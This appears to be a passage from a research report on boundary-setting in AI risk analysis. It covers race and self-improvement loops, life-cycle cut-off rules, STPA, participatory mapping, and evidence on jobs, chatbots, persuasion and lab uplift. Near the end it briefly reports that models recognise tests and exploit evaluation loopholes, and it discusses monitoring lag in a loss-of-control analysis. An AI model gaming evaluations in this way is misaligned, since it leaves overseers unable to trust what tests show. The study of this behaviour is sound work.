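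Armstrong and colleagues solve directly for the equilibrium, though they suggest that teams might reach it by cutting safety little by little in response to one another. Their assumptions are enough to calculate such a sequence. If two teams start at complete safety and take turns choosing the level that suits them best given the other's latest choice, the first team cuts its safety to 82%. The second responds with 70%, and the next choices are 62%, 57% and 54%, approaching 50%. Each response closes about 40% of the remaining distance, so the gain of this loop is about 0.6. An analyst who treated the rival's safety as fixed would find that the first team cuts its safety by 18 percentage points, little more than a third of the eventual 50.

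The strength of the loop depends on conditions that people can sometimes change. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, neither team gains from being the first to cut safety, so the race to lower safety never starts. When the two teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to hurry. An analysis of a rule that makes companies publish their progress should therefore include how competitors would respond.

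These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or µ for real companies. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a company in third place could release a dangerous system too. And it leaves out accidents that make a company more cautious, as OpenAI's did in August 2026. The model has a narrower use in setting a boundary, which is to show that a one-pass analysis of one company's safety decision, which holds its rivals' behavior fixed, can miss most of the effect under quite ordinary assumptions about rivalry.

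### AI that speeds up AI research

Better AI can make AI research more productive, which can in turn produce better AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither step is automatic, since a model may improve at general tasks without improving at whatever is holding research back. They add that the existence of a loop "supplies no growth law by itself". Determining whether the process fades or accelerates requires estimating the loop's gain.

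Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, do this by multiplying elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and they measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Their estimates make a loop with three steps:

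1. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.
2. Each point on the index raises effective research effort by about 9%, so 0.065 points raise it by about 0.6%.
3. Each 1% of extra research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1%, so the loop returns about 0.6%.

Multiplying these estimates gives a gain of about 0.6. For the acceleration to sustain itself without more people or computing power, each point on the index would have to raise research effort by 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

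The 9% is the weakest of the three numbers. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Over about the same period, the index scores of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points, starting with a model from February 2025, when the benefits of AI for programmers were not clearly above zero. Growth of 9% per point, compounded 16 times, gives a factor of four. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In another survey, by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true factor were two, each point would be worth about 4.4% and the gain would be about 0.3.

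The 9% estimate may also be too low for the newest models, because it is an average over more than a year and the benefit of each further point has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company would be unlikely to make that change if the agents contributed little, but we can't tell from the increase how much they contribute.

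With a gain below 1, progress continues because companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips, and the loop multiplies the growth that those outside inputs cause. If the estimates stayed constant, a gain of 0.6 would eventually multiply that growth by 2.5, and a gain of 0.3 by about 1.4. An analyst who left out the loop because it was found not to be self-sustaining could therefore be wrong about the pace of progress by a factor of two.

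The boundary of the analysis affects whether the loop appears self-sustaining. The estimate covers only the loop that runs through research on algorithms. Better models also earn money, which pays for chips and data that improve the models further. In the wider version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of these economic loops to that of the research loop, and the acceleration sustains itself if the sum exceeds 1. Suppose the research loop has a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops add 0.5, a figure invented here because several of the necessary elasticities have hardly been measured. An analysis of research alone would find that progress fades without new outside inputs, while one that included revenue would find that it accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their estimate for simplicity and because those loops are slower, which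 is reasonable for a forecast of the next year but hard to justify over ten years.

Acceleration may also stay within a narrow field. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, without improving as fast at work where success is harder to verify. Or it might speed up one part of training until another part becomes the bottleneck. If software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, for example, further research can at most double its speed. An analyst concerned with jobs or weapons therefore has to ask whether the acceleration reaches the capabilities that matter for those harms.

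In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the "returns to research effort", which has the same threshold of 1. These estimates are compatible with the figure of 0.6 because they describe a future in which AI does all of the research, while 0.6 describes the present, in which people still do much of it. If the returns stayed that high after full automation and there were no other obstacles, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues list several possible obstacles, including experiments that need ever more computing power and tasks that prove hard to automate. They agree that the threshold has not been reached, but think newer systems are likely approaching it.

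Once the gain exceeds 1, the result depends on how long each pass takes. Ord (2026) calls this the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and considers it neglected. Suppose that each pass produces 1.2 times the effect of the previous one and takes three months, which is about how long a large training run can now last. The four passes in one year add up to 5.4 times the first effect, and the eight passes in two years add up to 16.5 times. If a pass took only one month, the twelve passes in one year would add up to 39.6 times. Two analysts who agree about the gain can therefore reach very different conclusions if one assumes faster passes or looks a year further ahead.

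Ord also shows that capability cannot approach infinity at a particular date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Many published models produce such a date because they treat progress as continuous, which leaves out the time between one system and the next. He expects any real process to depart from these curves before that date. An analyst who reports a gain should also state the generation time and the period, since a large total means little without them.

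### Cut-off rules in life-cycle assessment

Environmental scientists had to decide where to stop tracing effects long before AI researchers did. A life-cycle assessment adds up the environmental effects of a product from its raw materials to its disposal. A computer chip needs silicon, electricity and a factory. The factory needs steel, the steelworks needs coal, and the coal mine needs trucks that contain computer chips. Nobody can trace every link, so standards for life-cycle assessment allow cut-off rules based on mass, energy or environmental significance. The European standard for construction products, EN 15804, allows analysts who lack data to ignore inputs that make up less than 1% of a process's mass and energy, as long as these total no more than 5% of the whole.

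A rule like this is less safe than it looks. Mass can be a bad guide to damage, because a gram of one chemical may do more harm than a tonne of gravel. The rule is also circular, since nobody can know that the ignored inputs are less than 5% of the total without knowing the total. And suppliers have their own suppliers, so the omissions recur at every stage.

Published estimates of the resulting error are large. Manfred Lenzen calculated in *Errors in Conventional and Input-Output-Based Life-Cycle Inventories* (2000) that conventional assessments can miss around 50% of the total, depending on the product. Matthews, Hendrickson and Weber found in *The Importance of Carbon Footprint Estimation Boundaries* (2008) that, in American industries, an industry's direct emissions are on average only 14% of the emissions of its whole supply chain. Adding emissions from the energy the industry buys brings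 the figure to 26%, so a company that reported only these would typically leave out about three-quarters of the total.

Researchers could estimate these errors because governments publish tables of what each industry buys from every other. If the average industry spends 50 cents of every dollar of sales on supplies, its suppliers spend 25 cents on theirs, and the next suppliers 12.5 cents. A feedback loop with a gain of 0.5 produces the same series, and economists have a method for adding it all up at once. The method has its own errors because the tables use broad averages, so a small firm making specialised chips may appear as an average electronics manufacturer. Yang, Heijungs and Brandão argued in 2017 that combining the tables with detailed data does not necessarily give a more accurate answer than the detailed data alone, even though the combination covers more of the supply chain.

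AI risk analysis has no equivalent of these tables. Nobody publishes annual estimates of how much each kind of AI capability adds to crime, unemployment or tension between states. An analyst can still use the idea that omissions add up, but the 50% figure describes supply chains and can't be used to estimate how much harm a threat model misses.

### Attributional and consequential assessment

Life-cycle assessment comes in two forms. An attributional assessment assigns a product its share of existing effects, while a consequential assessment estimates how effects would change because of a decision.

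Suppose a data centre uses a million kilowatt-hours of electricity from a grid that gets half its power from wind, with negligible emissions, and half from gas, at 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. An attributional assessment would use the average of 200 grams and assign the data centre 200 tonnes. Wind output doesn't rise to meet the new demand, so if gas plants supply all of the extra power, building the data centre adds 400 tonnes, which is what a consequential assessment would report. Both figures are right, but the attributional figure is suitable for dividing responsibility among everyone who uses the grid, since the shares add up to the total, while the consequential figure is suitable for deciding whether to build.

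Where an analysis cuts a causal chain can reverse its conclusion. Earlier studies had credited ethanol made from American corn with about 20% lower greenhouse-gas emissions than petrol. In 2008, Timothy Searchinger and colleagues pointed out that when American farmers sell corn for fuel, farmers elsewhere clear forest and grassland to grow the missing food. They calculated that, with this clearing included, corn ethanol would nearly double emissions over 30 years. Two years later, Thomas Hertel and colleagues estimated the emissions from cleared land at about a quarter of Searchinger's figure, which was still enough to cancel the benefit. The size of this indirect effect was very uncertain, but whether ethanol reduced emissions depended on it.

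Most risk analyses of AI models support a decision, such as whether to release the model, so they need the consequential form, which compares the outcome with what would happen if the company decided otherwise. An attributional analysis suits other purposes, such as an annual report on how much of last year's cybercrime involved AI. A developer that confuses the two might count a share of every crime in which its model played a part, although many would have happened without it, and leave out the hospital that shut down after a rushed repair, because the model played no part in writing the repair.

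### Keeping the pathways that could change the decision

The weakness of a size cutoff is that nobody knows how small is small enough. Analysts can settle this by looking at the decision they are informing, since they can safely leave out a pathway if including it could not have changed that decision. The following example returns to the flaw-finding model, with invented numbers for the harm its release would add to the baseline.

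| Pathway | Probability | Units of harm if it happens | Expected harm | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals attack hospitals and other targets | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Close to 20 |
| Rival states escalate their intrusions into a conflict | 0.1% | 50,000 | 50 | 5 to 500 |
| Students use the model to cheat in a programming course | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 |

Suppose that the company will release the model if the expected harm is below 60 units. If it counts only criminal attacks, it estimates 20 units and releases the model. Adding the central estimate for escalation raises the total to 70, so the company should hold the model back. The total is 25 at the low end of the range for escalation and 520 at the high end. The analysis must include escalation because its plausible range puts the total on either side of the limit, even though tenfold uncertainty is sometimes given as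 a reason to leave a pathway out. The analysis can leave out cheating by students, since even ten times the estimated harm would not bring the total near 60.

The rule is to include any pathway whose plausible range could change the decision. Escalation would change the decision if its expected harm exceeded 40 units, which at 50,000 units per conflict means a probability above 0.08%. Next, the company's analysts only need to find out whether the probability is above or below 0.08%, or whether a precaution, such as giving rival governments time to repair their systems first, would lower it enough.

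Which pathways the rule includes depends on the decision. If the limit were 600 units, the total would stay below it even in the worst case for escalation, so the company could drop that pathway. If the limit were 15, criminal attacks alone would rule out release, so escalation would also make no difference. Anyone who reuses the company's analysis for another decision should check the boundary again.

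The same calculation can include feedback loops. Suppose that the 50 units for escalation consist of 25 from the first round of intrusions and the rest from retaliation, with a gain of 0.5. An analyst who stops after one round adds 25 to the 20 from criminals, gets 45 and recommends release. Two rounds capture 75% of the loop's total effect, but the sum is 57.5, still below the limit. A third round raises it to 63.75, which exceeds the limit and changes the recommendation.

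The rule needs care with small pathways, because many of them could matter together. Raising the total from 20 to 60 would take 4,000 pathways of 0.01 units, which seems unlikely, but 40 pathways of 1 unit would also be enough. The analyst should therefore apply the test to everything left out as a group, and pay special attention to omissions that share a cause. If ten minor pathways all depend on criminals getting hold of the model, they will tend to happen together.

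Its more serious weakness is that somebody has to think of the pathway and then guess its range. People are often too confident in such guesses. An analyst who gave escalation a range of 5 to 30 units would calculate a highest possible total of 50 and use that figure to justify dropping escalation. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to prefer the narrow range. It would help if people who do not gain from the release set the ranges, and if they published the ranges for omitted pathways as well as included ones.

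### Limiting the conditions of use

Analysts can narrow the search for pathways by limiting what the system is for. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) borrows the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a system should work properly, such as motorways in daylight. Khlaaf argues that nobody has defined such conditions for general-purpose models, and that these models have so many possible uses, and therefore risks, that evaluating their safety is intractable.

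For the flaw-finding model, the domain might be testing a customer's own software, on an isolated copy, with an engineer present. Analysts could then examine that use thoroughly and treat any way of escaping those conditions as a separate hazard. This is better than testing a model in general, but the domain only limits where and how the system operates. It does not determine how far to follow the consequences. Rival governments might be just as frightened of a model used only on isolated copies of software, particularly if they doubt it will stay there. The limits also have to hold in practice, which is hard to ensure for a model that anyone can download.

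### Causal loop diagrams and simulations

The simplest method for finding pathways that analysts would otherwise miss is a causal loop diagram, in which arrows connect causes to effects. A plus sign on an arrow means that more of the cause leads to more of the effect, and a minus sign means that it leads to less. In an example by Kilian, the arrow from race dynamics to conflict has a plus sign, and the arrow from disinformation to trust has a minus sign. A loop reinforces itself if it has an even number of minus signs and dampens itself if the number is odd. If disinformation lowers trust, and lower trust leads to more disinformation, the loop has two minus signs and is therefore reinforcing.

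Drawing the diagram forces people to state how one thing leads to another, and it can reveal that two departments have each been studying half of the same loop. But the diagram doesn't show how strong the effects are, so a loop with a gain of 0.1 looks the same as one with a gain of 1.1. It also includes only the arrows that somebody drew. Both loops that Kilian marks in his example are reinforcing, in keeping with his interest in harmful feedback, and a reader might wrongly infer that nothing counteracts them.

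Simulation adds numbers and time to the analysis. In an agent-based model, the analyst creates simulated companies, governments or criminals, gives each of them rules of behaviour, and runs the model hundreds or thousands of times. Kilian recommends these models because interactions between the agents can produce results that nobody expected from the rules. For instance, a rule that makes one company more cautious might lead the others to speed up. He proposes such models for AI but reports no results from one.

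The modeller has to choose the number and kind of agents, and Kilian warns that too many make the model less useful and can introduce errors. Trust and power have no natural units, so the modeller must pick something measurable to stand for them and rely on experts to turn qualitative reports into scores. Above all, the agents can do only what the rules allow. If the modeller gives no company the option of pausing, none will pause in any of the thousand runs, and that consistency might look like evidence that real companies wouldn't pause.

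### System-theoretic hazard analysis

Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries use a more structured method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram showing who controls what, what instructions each controller gives, and what information comes back. Next, the analyst considers how each instruction could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or stop too soon. Finally, the analyst explains how each of these could happen.

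The method could uncover the rushed repair when applied to the flaw-finding model. The loss is harm to patients, and the hazardous state is a hospital running faulty software. A manager at the software firm controls the release of repairs, and one unsafe instruction is to release a repair before the tests have finished. The analyst would look for reasons the manager might give this instruction and come to the manager's fear of what criminals might find with the new model. A method that covers only component failures would probably miss this, because no component has failed.

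Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose AI agents write code for it. They based the company on public documents. Some of the gaps they found concern people rather than models. The documents name someone who can widen an AI system's deployment but nobody with the matching authority to narrow it. They also describe monitoring that can lag by 30 minutes, while an agent may act much faster. These are gaps in the public documents, and real companies may have filled them privately.

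The method requires analysts to set a boundary at the start but does not specify where. Carlucci and colleagues drew theirs around the company. They defined losses as outcomes that the developer's stakeholders would find unacceptable, such as stolen information or lost control over its code. They excluded losses to society because, they say, mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. That boundary is sensible for a company fixing its own procedures, but anyone who took the result as a complete account of the risk would miss the governments that fear the company's model, because the first step excluded them. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw different control diagrams and find different hazards, and they claim only that the method makes such judgements open to inspection.

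### Participatory mapping and boundary critique

If different people would find different hazards, it makes sense to ask more of them. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, did this for a program that helps officials in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The program turns the written law into rules, and a caseworker makes the final decision. Eight people from the city administration, civil society organisations and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between citizens and the city, helped map the system around the program through interviews, surveys and workshops. The researchers then used the maps for an STPA.

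The participants' contributions revealed hazards that the researchers could not have seen from the register alone. Applicants might be wrongly refused benefits, the system might get worse over time, and people might be unable to contest a wrong decision. The last hazard lies well outside the software. Even if a technical test showed that the rules matched the law perfectly, a person with an unusual case could still find that nobody will listen to a complaint. This analysis uses the same method as the one of the imaginary AI company but draws a much wider boundary, which confirms that the people using STPA set its scope.

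A study of eight participants in one city cannot show how often mapping finds something important. Neither benefit applicants nor the program's developers took part. de Troya and colleagues left out the developers because the study was mainly about the register, and chose ombudsmen and civil society groups because they understand both the system and its effects on citizens. These participants may well describe the problems more clearly than most applicants could, but ombudsmen hear from people who complain, and applicants who gave up without complaining may have had different experiences.

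The philosopher Werner Ulrich developed twelve questions for this situation in *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983). He argued that every plan depends on judgements about what and whom to consider, and that expertise alone cannot justify those judgements. The questions cover whose interests a plan serves, who has the power to decide, whose knowledge counts, and who speaks for affected people who have no part in the planning. Each question has two versions, about how things are and how they ought to be, and the differences between the answers give people specific points to dispute.

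For the flaw-finding model, the company decides on the release, its security staff supply the knowledge, and its customers get most of the benefit. Hospital patients bear part of the risk without having bought anything, and probably nobody in the discussion represents them. If asked who should, the company might invite a hospital association. The association could also reveal a new pathway by explaining that small hospitals cannot install repairs as quickly as the company had assumed.

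Ulrich's questions don't settle whom to include when the answers conflict, or when to stop asking. Hospitals, insurers, ambulance services and foreign governments could all claim a place, and each could name others who should have one. The company would also choose who answers the questions about its own choices. A regulator or an outside auditor could ask the questions instead, but someone would then have to decide where to set the regulator's boundary.

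## How well indirect and structural effects can be measured

Measuring an effect of AI means finding that something has changed and then showing that AI changed it. Economists who study young people's jobs have documented changes in great detail but still disagree about whether AI caused them. Researchers who study direct risks have trouble with both steps, yet analysts often justify leaving structural effects out of a risk analysis by saying that nobody can measure them, whereas anyone can test what a model will do.

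### Jobs for people in their early twenties

Some of the most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its payroll records to follow the full-time staff of the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people at a time. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Software developers and customer service staff have highly exposed jobs, while cleaners and manual labourers do not.

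Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% is the gap in employment between exposed and other occupations, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Exposed occupations employed 57% of young workers in 2022. Young people's employment then fell by 11% in those occupations and rose by 10% in the others, so total employment for the age group fell by only about 2% (0.57 × 89 + 0.43 × 110 ≈ 98). Hardly any of the gap came from dismissals. Young people left exposed jobs less often than before, but firms hired fewer of them.

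A gap like this can appear even when nobody is out of work. Suppose that exposed and unexposed occupations would each employ 100 young people, but five people who would have taken exposed jobs take unexposed ones instead. Exposed occupations then employ 95 people and unexposed ones 105, a gap of 9.5%, although all 200 people have jobs. Each switch widens the gap by two people because it removes one from the exposed group and adds one to the unexposed group.

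Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and the American economy was also changing around 2022. Interest rates rose, for example, and technology firms ended their pandemic hiring spree. The estimate barely changed when the team allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, or when it left out computer occupations.

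The pandemic is harder to rule out as an explanation. Compared with the least exposed occupations, employment of young people in the most exposed ones rose 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by late 2022. A return to normal would have ended there, so it doesn't explain the remaining fall of about 17 points.

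AI is a plausible cause of job losses among young people, partly because the losses are concentrated where it replaces people's work. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its Claude models to hand over a task or to help them do it themselves. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but didn't fall in the same way where they mostly use it for help.

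Education is the most awkward factor to control for. Among the youngest workers, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points compared with the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the difference halved to 9 points. If something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as pandemic disruption to schooling, 9 points is the better estimate. But AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case this comparison removes part of the effect the team wanted to measure. The payroll records can't show which explanation is right.

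The American Community Survey, a large national government survey, shows a smaller gap than the ADP records. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by only 2.2 points in the survey, which is within the margin of error, and by 13.2 points in the ADP records. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey accounts for some of the difference. The two sources agree closely about professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and disagree most about education, health and public administration. Young people in white-collar industries therefore do seem to have lost ground in exposed jobs, but the figure for the whole economy remains uncertain.

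### Remote work as a rival explanation

Firms adopted remote work shortly before generative AI, often in the same occupations. Supervising and training a beginner is harder at a distance, so remote work could make firms prefer experienced staff. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this with data on 407 million job advertisements and 243 million hires, the latter taken mainly from online résumés, in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025.

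One study found that occupations' exposure to AI and their exposure to remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that both rank occupations identically. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom. A study that measures only one kind of exposure will therefore pick up much of the other's effect. If remote work lowered the share of junior hires by 5 percentage points and AI had no effect, a study of AI exposure alone would still find a fall of roughly 0.77 × 5, or nearly 4 points.

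Lambert and Schindler compared occupations highly exposed to AI or remote work with much less exposed ones. For remote work, that is the difference between financial analysts and carpenters. Taken separately, each kind of exposure predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they included both at once, the effect of remote work stayed about the same, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

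Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment in the payroll data, and their 18-point difference fell only to 15. They also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted fewer junior hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. One possible reason is that Lambert and Schindler identify junior hires by position and work history, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age.

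Lambert and Schindler could check which firms had advertised remote jobs, and found that those firms later hired fewer juniors, but they had no equally good record of which firms had adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower growth even in AI-exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists, which remote work does not readily explain. The gap they measured also widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, well after most firms had moved to remote work. Remote work could have had a delayed effect, but AI seems likely to account for at least part of that recent widening.

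What governments should do depends on the answer. If remote work is the main cause, firms could bring beginners into the office more often or train them better online, but that would do little for someone whose tasks a machine now performs.

### Graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026

A third study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), looked for an effect in unemployment figures from a monthly government survey of households and found none. Fairlie and Wu reasoned that 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for its effects on new graduates to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in June, July and August compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees.

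They also counted people who had stopped looking for work but said they wanted a job. This raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader rate showed no significant increase in 2026. When they compared occupations, the link they found was with remote work.

These results are compatible with the payroll records. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed, so unemployment can stay flat while programming jobs disappear. AI may also have affected the comparison groups. If it raised unemployment by one point among young people both with and without degrees, the difference between the two groups would not change. And if AI had begun to reduce hiring in 2023, the summers of 2023 to 2025 would already include some of its effect. The survey is also fairly small for this purpose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same survey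 very noisy for narrow combinations of age and occupation, so the absence of a significant rise doesn't show that there was no rise.

The same labour market therefore supports quite different headlines, depending on who is compared with whom:

| Group | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workers of all ages in the most exposed occupations | The same group in November 2022 | Employment up about 4% |
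| All workers aged 22 to 25 | The same group in November 2022 | Employment down about 2% |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations | The same group in November 2022 | Employment down about 11% |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations | People of the same age in less exposed occupations | Employment 19% lower than if it had kept pace |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations | The least exposed occupations, allowing for education | Employment growth 9 points lower |
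| Junior share of new hires in exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations, allowing for remote work | Effect of AI often close to zero |
| Recent graduates in summer 2026 | Earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees | No significant rise in unemployment |

None of these results is wrong. The second row is useful for planning unemployment benefits, while the fourth matters more to a student choosing a career. To judge AI's effect, an analyst needs the comparison closest to the baseline, which is the labour market as it would have been without AI. Nobody can observe that labour market, and the three teams disagree largely about which group of workers best stands in for it.

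### From one user to everyone

A randomised trial creates its own baseline. Researchers assign people to groups by chance, so the groups differ on average only in what the researchers give them. These trials can measure how a chatbot affects its users. Several structural concerns start with such effects, including the concern that people will come to rely on AI for company or let it shape their opinions.

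Fang and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). The people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, depended on it more and spent less time with other people.

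That finding is weaker than it sounds because Fang and colleagues let participants choose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked for longer. Only the comparisons between types of voice and conversation have the strength of a randomised trial. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial can't show how participants would have felt without one.

Studies of persuasion have found larger effects. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

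An experiment that tests AI fundraising at one charity cannot show how much charities would raise if they all used AI. Suppose a canvasser raises $10 per person for a charity and an AI system raises $30. If only that charity uses the system, its income triples. But if people have only so much to give, much of the extra $20 would have gone to other charities, and once every charity uses AI, each may end up with about what it had before. People might also give more in total, or grow so tired of AI appeals that they stop answering.

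The same goes for elections. If AI moves voters three points towards whichever party uses it, and both parties use it equally, the result may not change. The effect on society could still be serious if one party can afford much more of it, or if voters stop trusting anything they read. An analyst who multiplied the effect on one voter by the number of voters could get the election result wrong and would miss any loss of trust.

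With loneliness, the effect on society could be much larger than the effect on one person. Suppose that people in a town spend ten hours a week with friends. Someone who starts using a chatbot loses one of those hours. If all her friends use chatbots too, they are less often free, and she loses another three hours whether or not she uses one herself. Here is what a trial with a few hundred participants would find at two different times:

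| | Non-users | Users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody else in town uses a chatbot | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1 hour |
| Almost everybody else uses one | 7 hours | 6 hours | 1 hour |

Both trials correctly measure a loss of one hour when one more person starts using a chatbot. But the town as a whole has gone from ten hours to six, and neither trial can detect the other three hours of that loss, because users and non-users lose them equally.

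Statisticians usually assume in such trials that one person's result doesn't depend on what the researchers give to somebody else. That is reasonable for headache pills, but it fails for anything that works through markets or friendships. Studies that compare AI users with non-users can be misleading for the same reason. Lambert and Schindler report that researchers in Denmark linked surveys of AI use to employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. The finding is reassuring about many fears, but such a comparison could miss a fall in pay that hit users and non-users alike, such as the fall in translators' fees.

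Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning whole communities. If they gave chatbots to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, they could compare six hours with ten. If they also gave chatbots to half the people in some towns, they could use the non-users there to measure how much people lose through their friends alone. Medical researchers use designs like these to find out whether a vaccine protects people who haven't had it.

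Such trials are feasible for schools and perhaps for workplaces. They can't measure effects on a national labour market, because each country has only one, or on rivalry between states. They also need to run for a long time, because people may take years to change their habits, and four weeks is a short time in which to detect the loss of friendships.

### A direct risk in the laboratory

Whether AI helps a beginner carry out dangerous laboratory work should be one of the easiest direct risks to measure, because an experimenter can give the AI to some people, withhold it from others and compare how many succeed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and gave them tasks resembling the steps needed to build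 a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If one more person with AI had succeeded and one fewer without it, the group with AI would have had the higher completion rate.

The trial had so few successes that its results are compatible with very different effects. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group. As a ratio, the AI could have cut the chance of success by more than three-quarters or nearly tripled it. To have a good chance of detecting even a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, Hong and colleagues would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had. The trial therefore does not show that AI gives no help, but it is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models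 made such work easy for beginners.

The individual steps gave more information because more people completed them. In the cell culture step, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The interval for that difference only just includes zero, so it seems more likely than not that AI helped at this step. Measuring the steps of a pathway is often more practical than waiting for the rare cases in which someone completes it.

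The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the difference between the most and least exposed occupations at 18 points, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 25. That estimate of a change in the labour market is much more precise than the laboratory trial's estimate of how much AI helps a beginner. The laboratory trial gives better evidence of cause, because it assigned the AI at random. Neither precision nor the ability to identify a cause depends on whether an effect is direct. Precision depends mostly on how common the outcome is and how many people researchers can observe, and identifying the cause depends mostly on whether they can control who is affected.

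Direct measurements also go out of date. Newer models may help beginners more, and the trial cannot show by how much. The trial covers only one part of the pathway, so analysts who quantify the whole risk have to estimate the other steps, such as obtaining materials and releasing the virus, by judgement, just as they would for a structural effect.

Testing a model without human participants is quicker, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Data can be poor even when harm has already happened and its cause is clear. Criminals' use of AI for fraud and blackmail is well documented, but Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

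### What an incident record can and cannot contain

One way to collect evidence of real-world harm is to record every reported incident. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) checked their list of risks against such a record in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes independent inspections of the companies that build the most capable systems. The list has four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

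They reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The four categories covered every incident except those involving specialised systems such as Waymo's self-driving cars, which fall outside the proposal, and those that did no very significant harm, such as a book on machine learning with invented citations.

The check is useful because a list that fails it is clearly incomplete. If the 300 entries were a random sample of reported incidents, finding none of a kind missing from the list would suggest that fewer than about 1% of reported incidents are of that kind. (In general, if something never occurs in *n* random cases, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*.) But this estimate covers only what somebody reported as an incident.

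A harm enters the database only if it happened to someone at a particular time and a person noticed it and connected it with an AI system. The criminal's break-in at the hospital would qualify, but the decline in hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found mostly would not, because it consists of vacancies that firms never advertised. A woman who would have become a junior programmer in 2021 but never gets an interview in 2026 has no event to report, and she may not know that AI was involved.

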